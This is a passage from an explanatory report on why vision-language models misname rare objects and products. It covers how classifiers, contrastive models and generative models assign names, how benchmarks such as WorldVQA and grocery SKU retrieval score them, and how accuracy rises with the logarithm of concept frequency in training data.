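# Why vision-language models misname rare objects and products, and when reading the label helps

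## How do models put names to pictures, and what is a long-tail object?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model trained on images together with text. Blind people use VLMs to find out which tin or packet they are holding, and retailers use them to match goods to an inventory. Like earlier image classifiers, these models name common things well, but they often give a rare product, species or artefact the name of something more familiar that looks similar.

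When a photo shows a bottle of cola from a small local bottler, with its red label turned half away from the camera, a model may well answer "Coca-Cola". The same model may give the right answer if the bottler's name faces the camera, because it can then read the name. This kind of reading is called optical character recognition (OCR), which means turning printed or handwritten text in an image into characters.

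The bottle is invented, but the same pattern occurs with real packaging. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, gave four VLMs 1,859 product photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. One showed a blue twelve-pack of Sprite Zero with the brand name cut off by the edge of the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 and Molmo) called it Pepsi. All four models also failed to identify a box of the medicine Mucinex in a photograph where it was blurred and turned on its side, with half of the "M" out of frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photograph, shifted just enough to include the whole "M".

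Text can also mislead a model. Molmo read the word "organics" on a carton of O Organics almond milk and named it Horizon Organic, although the two brands' cartons look completely different. A text cue is any writing in an image that points to an identity, whether rightly or wrongly.

Sprite is well known, so an object can be hard to name without being rare. The word "rare" covers several situations that need different remedies, and telling them apart requires some idea of how a model names an object.

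### Three kinds of model

The oldest design still in use is a classifier with a fixed list of classes. A network reduces the image to a row of numbers, a last layer uses them to compute a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Researchers have long trained and compared such classifiers on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, including goldfish and suspension bridge. A classifier trained on it can answer only with one of those classes, so it cannot name a local bottler's cola, which is not on the list.

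Adding a name to a fixed classifier means collecting labelled pictures of the new class and training again. This is harder for shops, because they track goods by stock-keeping unit (SKU), the exact variant on sale, down to flavour and size. Maminta and Atienza (2026) point out in *What Matters for Grocery Product Retrieval with Open Source Vision Language Models* that new SKUs and redesigned packages appear daily, and conclude that fixed classifiers are unsustainable in grocery retail.

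A contrastive model has no built-in list. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for texts, and both turn their input into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs. It adjusts both networks so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own text's vector, and away from the vectors of the other texts in the batch.

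After training, the user supplies the list of names as candidate texts, such as "a photo of a goldfish". The model returns the text whose vector is closest to the image's. Naming images this way, with no labelled training examples for the task, is called zero-shot classification.

The list can be changed by editing text. Maminta and Atienza treat grocery recognition as this kind of matching. For each photograph, their model ranks 409 written product descriptions, one for each SKU in the catalogue. CLIP's text network cuts off anything beyond 77 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the retailers' own descriptions often exceeded that limit and lost the details that distinguish similar products. Maminta and Atienza therefore used a language model to shorten them. A product is harder to find when its description leaves out its colour and size, even when the photograph is good.

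### What a 98% score means

Contrastive models measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. CLIP turns the similarities into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,s\,c_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s\,c_j}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the similarity between the image and the $i$-th text, $N$ is the number of texts on the list, and $s$ is a scale that the model learns in training. Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 because training became unstable above that.

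Suppose a contrastive model compares a picture of the local bottler's cola with three candidate names, with these invented similarities: 0.28 for Coca-Cola, 0.24 for Pepsi and 0.22 for Dr Pepper. Multiplying by a scale of 100 gives scores of 28, 24 and 22. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so the candidates have relative weights of $1$, $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ and $e^{-6} \approx 0.002$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives Coca-Cola about 98%, Pepsi 1.8% and Dr Pepper 0.2%.

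The right answer is not on the list, but the formula still divides 100% among the names supplied. If all three similarities were 0.10 lower, so that the picture fit every label worse, Coca-Cola would still get 98%. If the local cola were added to the list with a similarity of 0.30, it would get 88% and Coca-Cola would drop to 12%. The percentages also depend on the scale. At a scale of about 14, where CLIP's training starts, the original three similarities would give Coca-Cola only 50%. The 98% therefore ranks Coca-Cola above Pepsi and Dr Pepper, by a margin that the scale enlarges, but doesn't measure whether any of the three is right.

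SigLIP, a later family of contrastive models, replaces softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each pairing of image and text separately. The scores no longer have to total 100%, so all three colas could score low at once. The system still answers with the top-scoring name on the list unless someone sets a cutoff below which it gives no name. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested such cutoffs on six contrastive models, including SigLIP, in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They ran 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. No score they tried separated these forced errors from the correct answers at all cleanly.

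Putting every conceivable name on the list would give the model more wrong names to confuse with the right one. Accuracy fell for this reason when Miller and colleagues lengthened the list.

### Models that write their answer

A generative VLM takes an image and a question and generates a free-form answer. Most current ones have a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026). *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes how these parts work together in recent large models. The encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, one for each small patch. The projector, a small network, converts each vector into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question together, as if the patches were words. In the paper's experiments, the researchers trained only the projector. The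 language model had learned from text alone, so that is where it had learned any brand names it could produce.

The answer comes out one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_L$ is a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that at each step the model either takes the most likely next token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. For the cola bottle, the first token or two largely determine the name. Once "Coca" is in the answer, "Cola" is almost certain to follow, and the picture has little further influence on the name.

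Such a model isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can produce names that nobody anticipated. This also makes its answers harder to mark. "A bottle of cola" correctly describes a local brand but doesn't help someone who wants to know which cola it is. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) therefore uses a second language model to distinguish between answers that are wrong, answers that are correct but too general, and cases where the model declines to name the object. Entity recognition means giving the specific name, such as the model of a car rather than just "car". For products, the standard can be strict. Garg and colleagues counted "Coke Zero" as an error when the product was Diet Coke.

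Many recent VLMs also write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a painting of two bearded men in reddish robes. One line of reasoning described the men and the dim room, identified the men as scholars, and ended with the title *The Two Doctors*, which it attributed to Tissot. Another mentioned two keys lying beside the seated man. Keys are the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, so they helped identify the painting roughly as a legible label helps identify a bottle, and this line of reasoning ended with the correct answer, Saints Peter and Paul.

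In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the three designs on ordinary objects, using 31,250 ImageNet pictures whose labels they had first corrected by hand. The best fixed-list classifier, EVA-02, scored 90%, and the best contrastive model, a version of SigLIP 2, scored 87%. Among generative VLMs, GPT-4o (from 2024) scored 82% and the newer Qwen3-VL 77%.

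The generative models' scores depend a good deal on the prompt. LLaVA-OneVision, another 2024 model, scored 53% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names, and 71% when the prompt had no list and the researchers matched the model's free answer to the nearest class. Part of the difference arose because the model sometimes gave names that weren't on the list, despite being told to choose from it.

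These are scores for common things, because Kisel and colleagues left out most of the wildlife that is hard to tell apart. They also found that 1,345 of the pictures, about 4%, showed nothing that fits any of the 1,000 classes. They counted every answer on those pictures as correct because no right answer existed. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but the benchmark therefore cannot penalise the error in the cola example, a confident choice from a list that lacks the true name.

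### The long tail

A few kinds of object appear in an enormous number of training examples, while most appear in very few. The common kinds are the head of the distribution, and the many rare ones are its long tail. The number of training examples that show a given kind is its concept frequency. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated this number for 4,029 concepts in five collections of image-text pairs, the largest with about 400 million pairs. They counted an example only if the concept appeared in the caption and an automatic tagging model also found it in the picture. Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. Eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird were among the scarcest.

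Mostly the same concepts were scarce in every collection, even though different teams gathered and filtered the data differently. This suggests that the imbalance comes from the internet itself. The true tail is probably longer than this count suggests, because the concepts came from existing test sets, and none of the 17 classification sets among them consists of packaged goods.

Models tend to be less accurate on concepts that appear rarely in their training data, and benchmarks now distinguish between common and rare objects. *WorldVQA*, a 2026 benchmark, ranges from common "head" objects to what it calls "long-tail rarities".

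Whether an object is in the long tail depends on how often it appears in the training data, not on how common it is in the world. A brand of biscuit may be in every kitchen in a country but hardly ever appear on the English-language web pages that supply much of that data. Garg and colleagues suspect this is true of products from non-English-speaking countries, though they did not test it.

### Four things that "rare" can mean

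The different meanings of "rare" correspond to different kinds of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it is used on in practice.

A class may be absent from training altogether, perhaps because the local bottler never put a photograph online. The set of classes has then shifted between training and use. Outsiders can seldom check for this in commercial models, because the makers do not disclose their training data. A class missing from training is also easy to confuse with one missing from the list of candidate names. A contrastive model may have trained on thousands of pictures of an object and still misname it because the user left its name off the list, in which case the remedy is to add the name.

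Eggnog, by contrast, has some training examples, but few, so any shift is in how often it appears. If eggnog is as rare in use as it was in training, there is no shift. The model does badly on the few eggnog images it sees, and those failures barely affect an average over all images. The proportions do shift when a system is used somewhere full of tail objects. Udandarao and colleagues deliberately created that situation with a test set of 130,000 pictures spread evenly over 290 of the scarcest concepts.

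The Sprite pack fits neither description. Sprite is common, and the training data almost certainly contain many pictures of it, but probably few show a pack with the name cut off. Statisticians call this change in the appearance of a familiar class covariate shift. Another photograph in the set showed a bag of Tide Pods with only "Tid" and "DS" visible. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave the full name, Llama gave only "Tide", and Molmo recognised laundry detergent but didn't name the brand. Concept frequency is a poor guide to such errors because it counts how often a class appears, not how often it appears with its name partly hidden.

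Some products are launched or redesigned after the training data were gathered, which is a shift over time. A newly launched drink is an absent class, at least until the next round of training. The system in *A Visual RAG Pipeline for Few Shot Fine Grained Product Classification* (2025) handles new products by keeping sample pictures in a database that a VLM consults, so a shop can add a product with a few samples and no retraining. A redesigned package keeps its old name but looks different, so every training picture of it goes out of date at once. The brand name is usually still printed on the new package, though, and a model that can read it can use it as a clue when the colours and shapes no longer match.

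## How often do current models misname rare objects and products?

The error rate depends on which objects a test includes and which answers count as correct. In *WorldVQA*, a broad naming test from January 2026, the best model gave the right name for fewer than half the pictures. In a grocery test from May 2026, the best model picked the right product for 77% of photographs. Neither figure is the error rate someone would see when photographing ordinary things.

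### A naming test without readable text

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, built *WorldVQA* to measure whether a model can name what is in a picture without reading the answer or working it out in several steps. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories. An eighth of the questions are about objects and products, and the other categories include wildlife, buildings, vehicles, brands and famous people. The examples in Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* include a freesia, the Cape of Good Hope, a shell bag, the EgyptAir logo and the chestnut shortwing, a small bird.

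Ten annotators chose subjects that ranged from very common to very rare, and used only pictures without labels, watermarks or captions. The team compared each picture with two large public collections, LAION and Common Crawl, and replaced near-duplicates with stills from videos. This made it unlikely that a model had memorised a picture together with its name. Another annotator answered each question without knowing the official answer, and the team checked every question where the two answers differed.

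The answer has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong if the picture shows a Bichon Frise. The researchers asked each model for as much detail as possible and used a language model to mark the replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. They checked 160 of these marks by hand and disagreed with three.

The table gives the January 2026 results for seven of the models. The overall figures cover about 3,000 questions and exclude those about famous people, because several commercial models refuse to identify them.

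| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong or too general | F-score, objects and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | 44.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 9.1% | 68.7% | 19.1 |

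The F-score in the last column combines two figures: the share of all questions that a model got right, $a$, and the share it got right among those it tried to answer, $c$. It is their harmonic mean:

$$F = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

GPT-5.1 answered 24.5% of all questions correctly and 29.3% of those it attempted. Its overall F-score, the harmonic mean of these two percentages, is 26.7. A model can therefore raise its score slightly by declining a question it would have got wrong.

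GPT-5.2 named more things correctly than GPT-5.1, but it also gave more wrong answers, because GPT-5.1 declined to answer about one question in six. Someone who would rather have no name than a false one might prefer GPT-5.1. The published scores do not separate false names from overly general ones, so calling a can of Sprite "Pepsi" and calling it "a soft drink" would both count as wrong, although only the first is a misnaming. The researchers noticed that models often used general words such as "flower" when the picture showed a particular species.

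Moonshot made both the test and the second-place model, Kimi. Its annotators took their first subjects from the company's internal word lists and used Kimi and GPT models to suggest more. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each picture supported its official answer. These steps could have tilted the selection towards things that Kimi and Gemini can identify, and those two models scored about ten points higher than the rest. The paper reports no test for this bias.

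Scores varied by subject. Gemini 3 Pro had an F-score of 59.4 on sports and 52.4 on brands, but 45.1 on nature. Moonshot's researchers suspect that models do better on sports and brands because the web has so many pictures of them.

To check whether the harder questions were about rarer things, the researchers looked up how frequent each name is in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of image-text pairs. Names in the easy questions were mostly among the most frequent, and names in the harder ones ranked lower. This supports a link between rarity and error, but only loosely, because the researchers did not report accuracy at each level of frequency, and a word's frequency in captions is only a rough guide to how often the object appears in pictures.

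Some of the questions are about common things. One asks for the exact model of a phone, which is an iPhone 17 Pro. Millions of people own one, but it is an absent class for GPT-4o because Apple launched it in September 2025, and GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, cannot have trained on pictures of it.

### Why 47% is not an everyday score

To choose the final questions, Moonshot's researchers tested five leading models on all the candidates. They removed every question that all five models answered correctly and a random selection of those that most models answered correctly. As a result, 28% of the remaining questions were ones that none of the five had answered correctly. A model of similar ability is unlikely to score much above 72%, however well it does on ordinary photographs.

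An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Suppose that researchers start with 1,000 pictures:

- All five screening models name 500 of them correctly, and so does the model under test.
- Another 250 are easy, and the model gets 200 of those right.
- It gets 45 right out of 150 of medium difficulty.
- It gets none right out of 100 hard ones.

The model names 745 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, or 74.5%. The researchers then drop the first 500 and keep a random 110 of the 250 easy pictures, of which the model gets 88 right. This leaves 360 pictures, with a mix of easy, medium and hard close to that of *WorldVQA*. On these, the same model with the same answers gets 133 right, or 37%.

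If the starting pictures deliberately included rare items, as Moonshot's did, the 74.5% is not an everyday rate either. Measuring an everyday rate would require a representative sample of the pictures people send to models.

Other teams select questions in a similar way. For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of their 2,000 questions until at least one leading model got it wrong. The best model they then tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64.0%. The questions test reasoning about pictures rather than naming, but the same caution applies. Such tests are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will fail in use.

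### Scores from later in 2026

In July 2026 Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, published scores for five newer models on a variant called "WorldVQA ForceAnswer". Claude Fable 5 scored 56.7%, Kimi K3 51.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 39.1% and GPT-5.5 38.5%. The announcement does not define the variant, but its name suggests that models had to answer every question.

If that is the only change, the January results put an upper limit on its effect. Kimi K2.5 declined 2.1% of the questions, so guessing all of those correctly would have raised its score to only 48.4%, below Kimi K3's 51.0%. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 could have reached at most 33.4%, below GPT-5.5's 38.5%. Both model families therefore seem to have improved. Claude Opus 4.5, however, could have reached 40.2%, which is more than Opus 4.8 scored, so the new rule could account for all of the small rise between those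 two.

LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 49.4% for a Meta model in October 2026, taken from Meta's model card. The model could use tools during the test. If those tools included web search, the score partly measures how well the model looks up names, not just how well it recalls them.

### Finding the right tin of soup

The grocery test is closer to a practical task because the names come from a catalogue and the text on the packaging stays visible. Maminta and Atienza used it to compare 190 openly available contrastive models, with front-facing photographs and their catalogue of 409 SKUs.

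The main measure is Recall@K, the share of photographs for which the right product is among the model's top K candidates:

$$\text{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}[r_q \le K]$$

$Q$ is the number of photographs, and $r_q$ is the rank the model gave the correct product for photograph $q$. Each term in the sum is 1 if $r_q \le K$ and 0 otherwise.

The best model, a version of SigLIP 2 with 1.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ranked the right product first for 77.0% of the photographs (Recall@1), in the top three for 92.3% (Recall@3) and in the top five for 94.5% (Recall@5). It put the wrong product first for 23% of the photographs, but in most of those cases, 15.3% of the total, the right product was second or third.

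So the model usually included the right product in its shortlist but ranked a wrong one first. In one example, the photograph showed a red can of chicken corn chowder. The top candidate was chicken and dumplings, and all four wrong products in the top five came in red cans. Maminta and Atienza suggest adding a second model to reorder the shortlist, but they did not test one.

Training data made a large difference. A medium-sized CLIP model with 150 million parameters reached a Recall@1 of 44.3% when trained on the web data OpenAI collected for the original CLIP. The same design reached 60.8% when trained on DataComp, a dataset filtered for captions that match their pictures. The DataComp version also beat a model almost three times as large trained on OpenAI's data, which scored 56.8%.

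Filtering may not explain all of that gain, because the collections also differ in size. OpenAI's had 400 million pairs. DataComp's advantage was 7.3 points over LAION-2B, a less strictly filtered collection of two billion pairs. Too little data clearly hurts accuracy. ResNet-50, an older network design, scored 40.5% after training on OpenAI's collection but 1.8% after training on 15 million pictures from the photo site Flickr. Sharper pictures did not help beyond a certain point. One SigLIP 2 model scored 70.1% with pictures 384 pixels wide and 70.0% at 512 pixels.

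A real shop would probably see more errors than this. Its catalogue may hold many times the 409 products in the test, and customers don't always point the front of a packet at the camera. A new product may also be missing from the catalogue, whereas in the test the right description was always on the list.

### Are these two listings the same product?

A related problem arises in online shops, where two sellers may photograph and describe the same shoe differently, while two shoes that look alike may have different heels. *PURE* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generative VLMs on such cases in November 2026, using real listings. At the base level, two listings match if they show the same design, even in different colours or sizes. At the variant level, roughly that of an SKU, colour and size must match too.

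The main test has 1,457 multiple-choice questions about the skills that matching requires, such as reading a package, spotting a difference between two pictures, or choosing the rule that makes two listings different products. Overall scores ranged from 47.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, to 86.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.7%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%.

All ten models did best at interpreting written descriptions, where Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 96.8%. Most did worst at deciding which rule applied, where Gemini averaged 71.8%. Scores for spotting visual differences varied widely. Gemini scored 81.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 80.3%, but Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and Kimi K3 38.0%.

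These rates don't reflect everyday use either, because You et al. wrote the questions from pairs of listings that two existing matching systems had both got wrong. They also ran most models without extended reasoning, and when they turned it on for six of them, overall scores rose by 5.0 to 13.8 points.

They then asked the models whether two listings matched, using 330 pairs at the base level and 211 at the variant level. At the base level, the models were on average 17.2 points better at recognising true matches than mismatches, so their typical mistake was to accept a lookalike. At the variant level, they were 15.4 points better at recognising mismatches, so they more often split one product into two. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on the main test, had larger gaps in the same directions, of 20.0 points at the base level and 37.2 at the variant level. A shop that merges two lookalikes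 may send a customer the wrong shoes, whereas one that splits a product gets a duplicate in its catalogue.

Sellers' wording caused some of the errors. In one task, the models had to choose which rule, if any, made two listings different at the base level. When You and colleagues removed the listings' titles, all ten models improved, by 8.2 points on average, because they had been treating differences in wording as differences between products. The titles did help when the products really were different. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 17.5 points, a larger effect than the titles had in either direction.

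### Do larger models know more rare objects?

By 2024, many developers of small VLMs reported scores close to those of much larger models. In *UOUO*, Pi, Wu and colleagues (2024) suspected that the small models had lost knowledge of rare objects, which the usual benchmarks hardly tested.

The researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to list tools that specialists in various branches of manufacturing know and most other people don't. They collected pictures of these tools from the web and removed the backgrounds, so that models couldn't identify a bulldozer, for example, from the building site around it. Each question showed four objects in a grid and asked where the named one was. Random guessing would score 25%.

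When the other three objects were chosen at random, the smallest model, LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, found the named tool 69.5% of the time, and GPT-4o found it 88.1% of the time. When the other three looked similar to the tool, the scores fell to 41.6% and 67.8%, and the gap between the models grew from about 19 points to 26.

This fits Pi and colleagues' suspicion but doesn't prove it. They did not run the same kind of test with common objects, so the small models may just be worse at telling similar things apart, whether rare or not. The task is also easier than naming, because the question supplies the name.

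Newer results suggest that size helps with some tasks more than others. In *WorldVQA*, Qwen3-VL scored 23.5% with 235 billion parameters and 17.7% with 32 billion. In the multiple-choice test by You and colleagues, Qwen3.5 scored 59.2% with 397 billion parameters and 58.2% with 27 billion. In both pairs, the larger model uses fewer parameters for each token than the smaller one. One possible explanation is that the unused parameters still store names, which helps with recall more than with comparing two pictures, but two pairs of models are not enough to establish that. Size is not the only factor, since Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored about twice as high as the larger Qwen3-VL.

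### Whose objects are in the pictures

Some objects are scarce in training data because the people who own them put few pictures online. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues ran publicly available recognition systems on photographs of household goods from homes around the world. The systems did markedly worse on goods from poorer households. Several labelled a bar of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

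Soap is common everywhere, and DeVries and colleagues traced most of the errors to familiar things that looked different from the usual pictures or appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. This is covariate shift, like the cropped Sprite pack, but it mainly affects people in poorer countries. The systems tested in the study are long out of date, so the results don't show how large the gap is in current models.

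Objects made for disabled people are often rare in the stricter sense. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024) tested 25 versions of CLIP in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*. Accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on photographs taken by blind and low-vision people than on pictures from the web, partly because of poor lighting and other image quality problems. The models were also worse at recognising objects made for disabled people, such as Braille devices, than other objects, and captions in three large training datasets rarely mentioned such objects.

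The 2025 study by Garg and colleagues, which included half-visible Sprite and Mucinex packages, shows that generative VLMs also have trouble with photographs taken by blind people. The newer benchmarks would mostly miss this problem, because Moonshot's team kept only clear, unambiguous pictures, and Maminta and Atienza used only photographs of the front of the package. Moonshot tried to balance its subjects geographically by limiting those specific to China to less than half of each category. But it published no scores by country or income, so a model could do badly on household goods from Burkina Faso without noticeably lowering its total score.

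### How scoring changes the result

GPT-4o scored 22.2% on *WorldVQA* but 82% on the common objects in Kisel and colleagues' corrected ImageNet test. Much of that difference comes from the objects themselves, but scoring also matters. Kisel and colleagues measured its effect by changing the scoring rules on the same pictures.

In one test, GPT-4o classified 625 ImageNet pictures, one from each of 625 classes, and was scored against the original labels. It scored 99.6% when choosing between the official label and three random wrong ones, 90.7% when the three wrong labels were ones that another model tended to confuse with the official label, and 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 class names. A multiple-choice test with random alternatives would hide most of the errors this report covers, because models usually misname an object as something similar.

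GPT-4o's 99.6% score includes credit for repeating labelling mistakes. Kisel and colleagues' annotators had rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 pictures, but the test still counted that label as correct. GPT-4o chose the original label almost every time, presumably because the random alternatives fitted even less well.

Models also sometimes reply with a name that isn't on the list. With all 1,000 names in the prompt, GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of the pictures and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier studies counted all such replies as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder's vectors to convert each one to the class name closest in meaning. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's score from 53% to 63%, but GPT-4o's by only about one point.

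Off-list replies were most common for pictures that fit none of the 1,000 classes, where LLaVA-OneVision gave them 42.5% of the time. Some of those replies may well have been correct. ImageNet has no class for seagulls, so a model can name one correctly only by going off the list. The same is true of any rare object missing from a list, and strict scoring would count the correct name as an error.

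Free answers also need some kind of conversion. If a marker accepts only the exact class name, "notebook computer" is wrong when the label is "laptop". Earlier studies that matched text this literally found that models did worse without a list than with one. When Kisel and colleagues matched by meaning, two of the four models they tested both ways did better without a list. But their method tends to be lenient, because it turns every reply into one of the 1,000 names, so a vague or mistaken reply can match the right class by luck. Moonshot's rule is much stricter and rejects any answer less specific than the official one.

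Faulty labels also distort comparisons between models. About one ImageNet picture in seven had a wrong original label or fitted no class. After the corrections, GPT-4o's score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%. The gap shrank from almost 14 points to less than 8. Part of GPT-4o's gain was automatic, because any answer now counts as right for pictures that fit no class.

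Labels for rare things are probably even less reliable, since fewer people can check them. When a model's answer differs from the label on a picture of a rare weasel, the label may be wrong.

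## Why are objects that are rare in training data recognised less well?

A model learns a name from the pictures that appear with it. The usual explanation for errors on rare objects is that a few pictures create only a weak link between the name and the object's appearance, so the model may match a new picture to the name of a similar object instead. Researchers have clearly shown that accuracy rises with how often a concept appears in the training data. They are less sure how much frequency itself contributes to this rise, because many rare things, such as species of finch, are also hard to tell apart.

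### Counting objects in a training set

Nobody labels hundreds of millions of web pictures by hand, so researchers estimate how often each object appears. Udandarao and colleagues counted an example only if they found the concept in both the caption and the picture. To search the captions, they reduced words to their dictionary forms and indexed which captions contained each word. To search the pictures, they ran an automatic tagger called RAM++, giving it each concept's name and a short description.

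They required a match in both the caption and the picture because captions often don't describe the picture. In a collection of 15 million pairs from Flickr, 36% had no concept in common, probably because people on Flickr tend to write about the occasion rather than the objects. In LAION-400M, the largest of the five collections, the figure was 5%.

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) estimated how common each class was from captions alone, so they handled about 60 gigabytes of text instead of 10 terabytes of pictures. Because one thing can have several names, they asked ChatGPT for synonyms for each class, such as "running shoes" for "sneaker", and collected every caption that contained any of them. A second language model then discarded captions about something else, since a search for "tiger" also finds tiger sharks and Tiger Woods. In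 a small sample checked by hand, more than 85% of the captions they kept were relevant. They could not measure how many relevant captions they had missed, and a caption count also misses anything in a picture that its caption doesn't mention.

### Ten times the examples for each step up

Both teams found that accuracy rises with frequency. Udandarao and colleagues tested ten contrastive models on 17 classification sets and found that average accuracy rose in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency:

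$$A \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Here $f$ is the number of training examples that show the concept, $A$ is the accuracy in per cent, $a$ is the accuracy with a single example, and $b$ is the gain in percentage points each time $f$ grows tenfold.

Suppose that $b$ is 10 and that a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after training on 200 examples. On this trend it would need 2,000 examples to reach 40%, 20,000 to reach 50% and 200,000 to reach 60%, so doubling its accuracy would take 1,000 times as many examples.

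The real slopes vary. This table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of five of the models on concepts at different frequencies. The first four share one network design, and the fifth is almost three times as large.

| Training data and model | None found | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
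| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, larger model | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

Frequency grows about a thousandfold from the second column of figures to the last. Over that range, the CC-12M model gains 31.5 points, or about 10 for each tenfold increase. The two LAION-400M models gain about 6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 30% to 60% would take 100,000 times as many examples, although the LAION models start well above 30%.

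The table also shows that how well a model recognises a concept depends on more than the number of examples of it in the training data. For concepts with one to ten examples, the CC-3M model averages 12%, while the LAION model of the same design averages 52%. The LAION model trained on far more pictures of other things, and having learned many kinds of bird may help it recognise one it has hardly seen. Errors in counting the examples could also explain part of the difference.

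### Two control experiments

Models might score well on common concepts simply because large training sets contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to test pictures. A model trained on the rest was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency.

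They also found the trend in a model trained only on 30 million computer-generated pictures and captions, which had a different mix of concepts from the web's. This makes it less likely that some peculiarity of web data produces the trend, but the control is imperfect because image generators are also poor at drawing rare things. In the same study, three of them often drew the wrong bird or aircraft. Synthetic pictures of a rare object may therefore be inaccurate as well as few.

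### Tests made of rare things

If frequency matters this much, a test of rare concepts should be hard for every model. Udandarao and colleagues built such a test, *Let It Wag!*, from 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts. Half of these concepts had fewer than 100 matching examples in LAION-400M. The team collected pictures posted after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand.

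All 40 contrastive models tested scored lower on *Let It Wag!* than on ImageNet. The paper reports drops of up to 20 points, but its full results show gaps from 11.5 to 36.8 points. The largest OpenAI CLIP model in those results scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on *Let It Wag!*.

The gap between the two tests can't be attributed to rarity alone, because they differ in other ways. Many of the 290 concepts in *Let It Wag!* are particular birds, dog breeds or versions of an airliner, and a model has to distinguish an Airbus A310 from an early A300. But *Let It Wag!* has fewer than a third as many classes as ImageNet, which should make it easier.

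CLIP models score between 60% and 80% on ImageNet overall, but Parashar and colleagues found more than ten rare classes on which accuracy was below 10%. One is the night snake, a small North American snake that two generative VLMs from 2023, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, also failed to recognise. The researchers then tested LLaVA-1.5 on a sample of other rare classes, and it failed on all of them.

The night snake is an extreme case. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M averaged 55.2% accuracy on the rarest fifth of ImageNet classes and 64.8% on the rest. A model of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many image-text pairs, averaged 61.0% and 68.0%, so the gap shrank from 9.6 points to 7.0.

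### Why different datasets lack the same things

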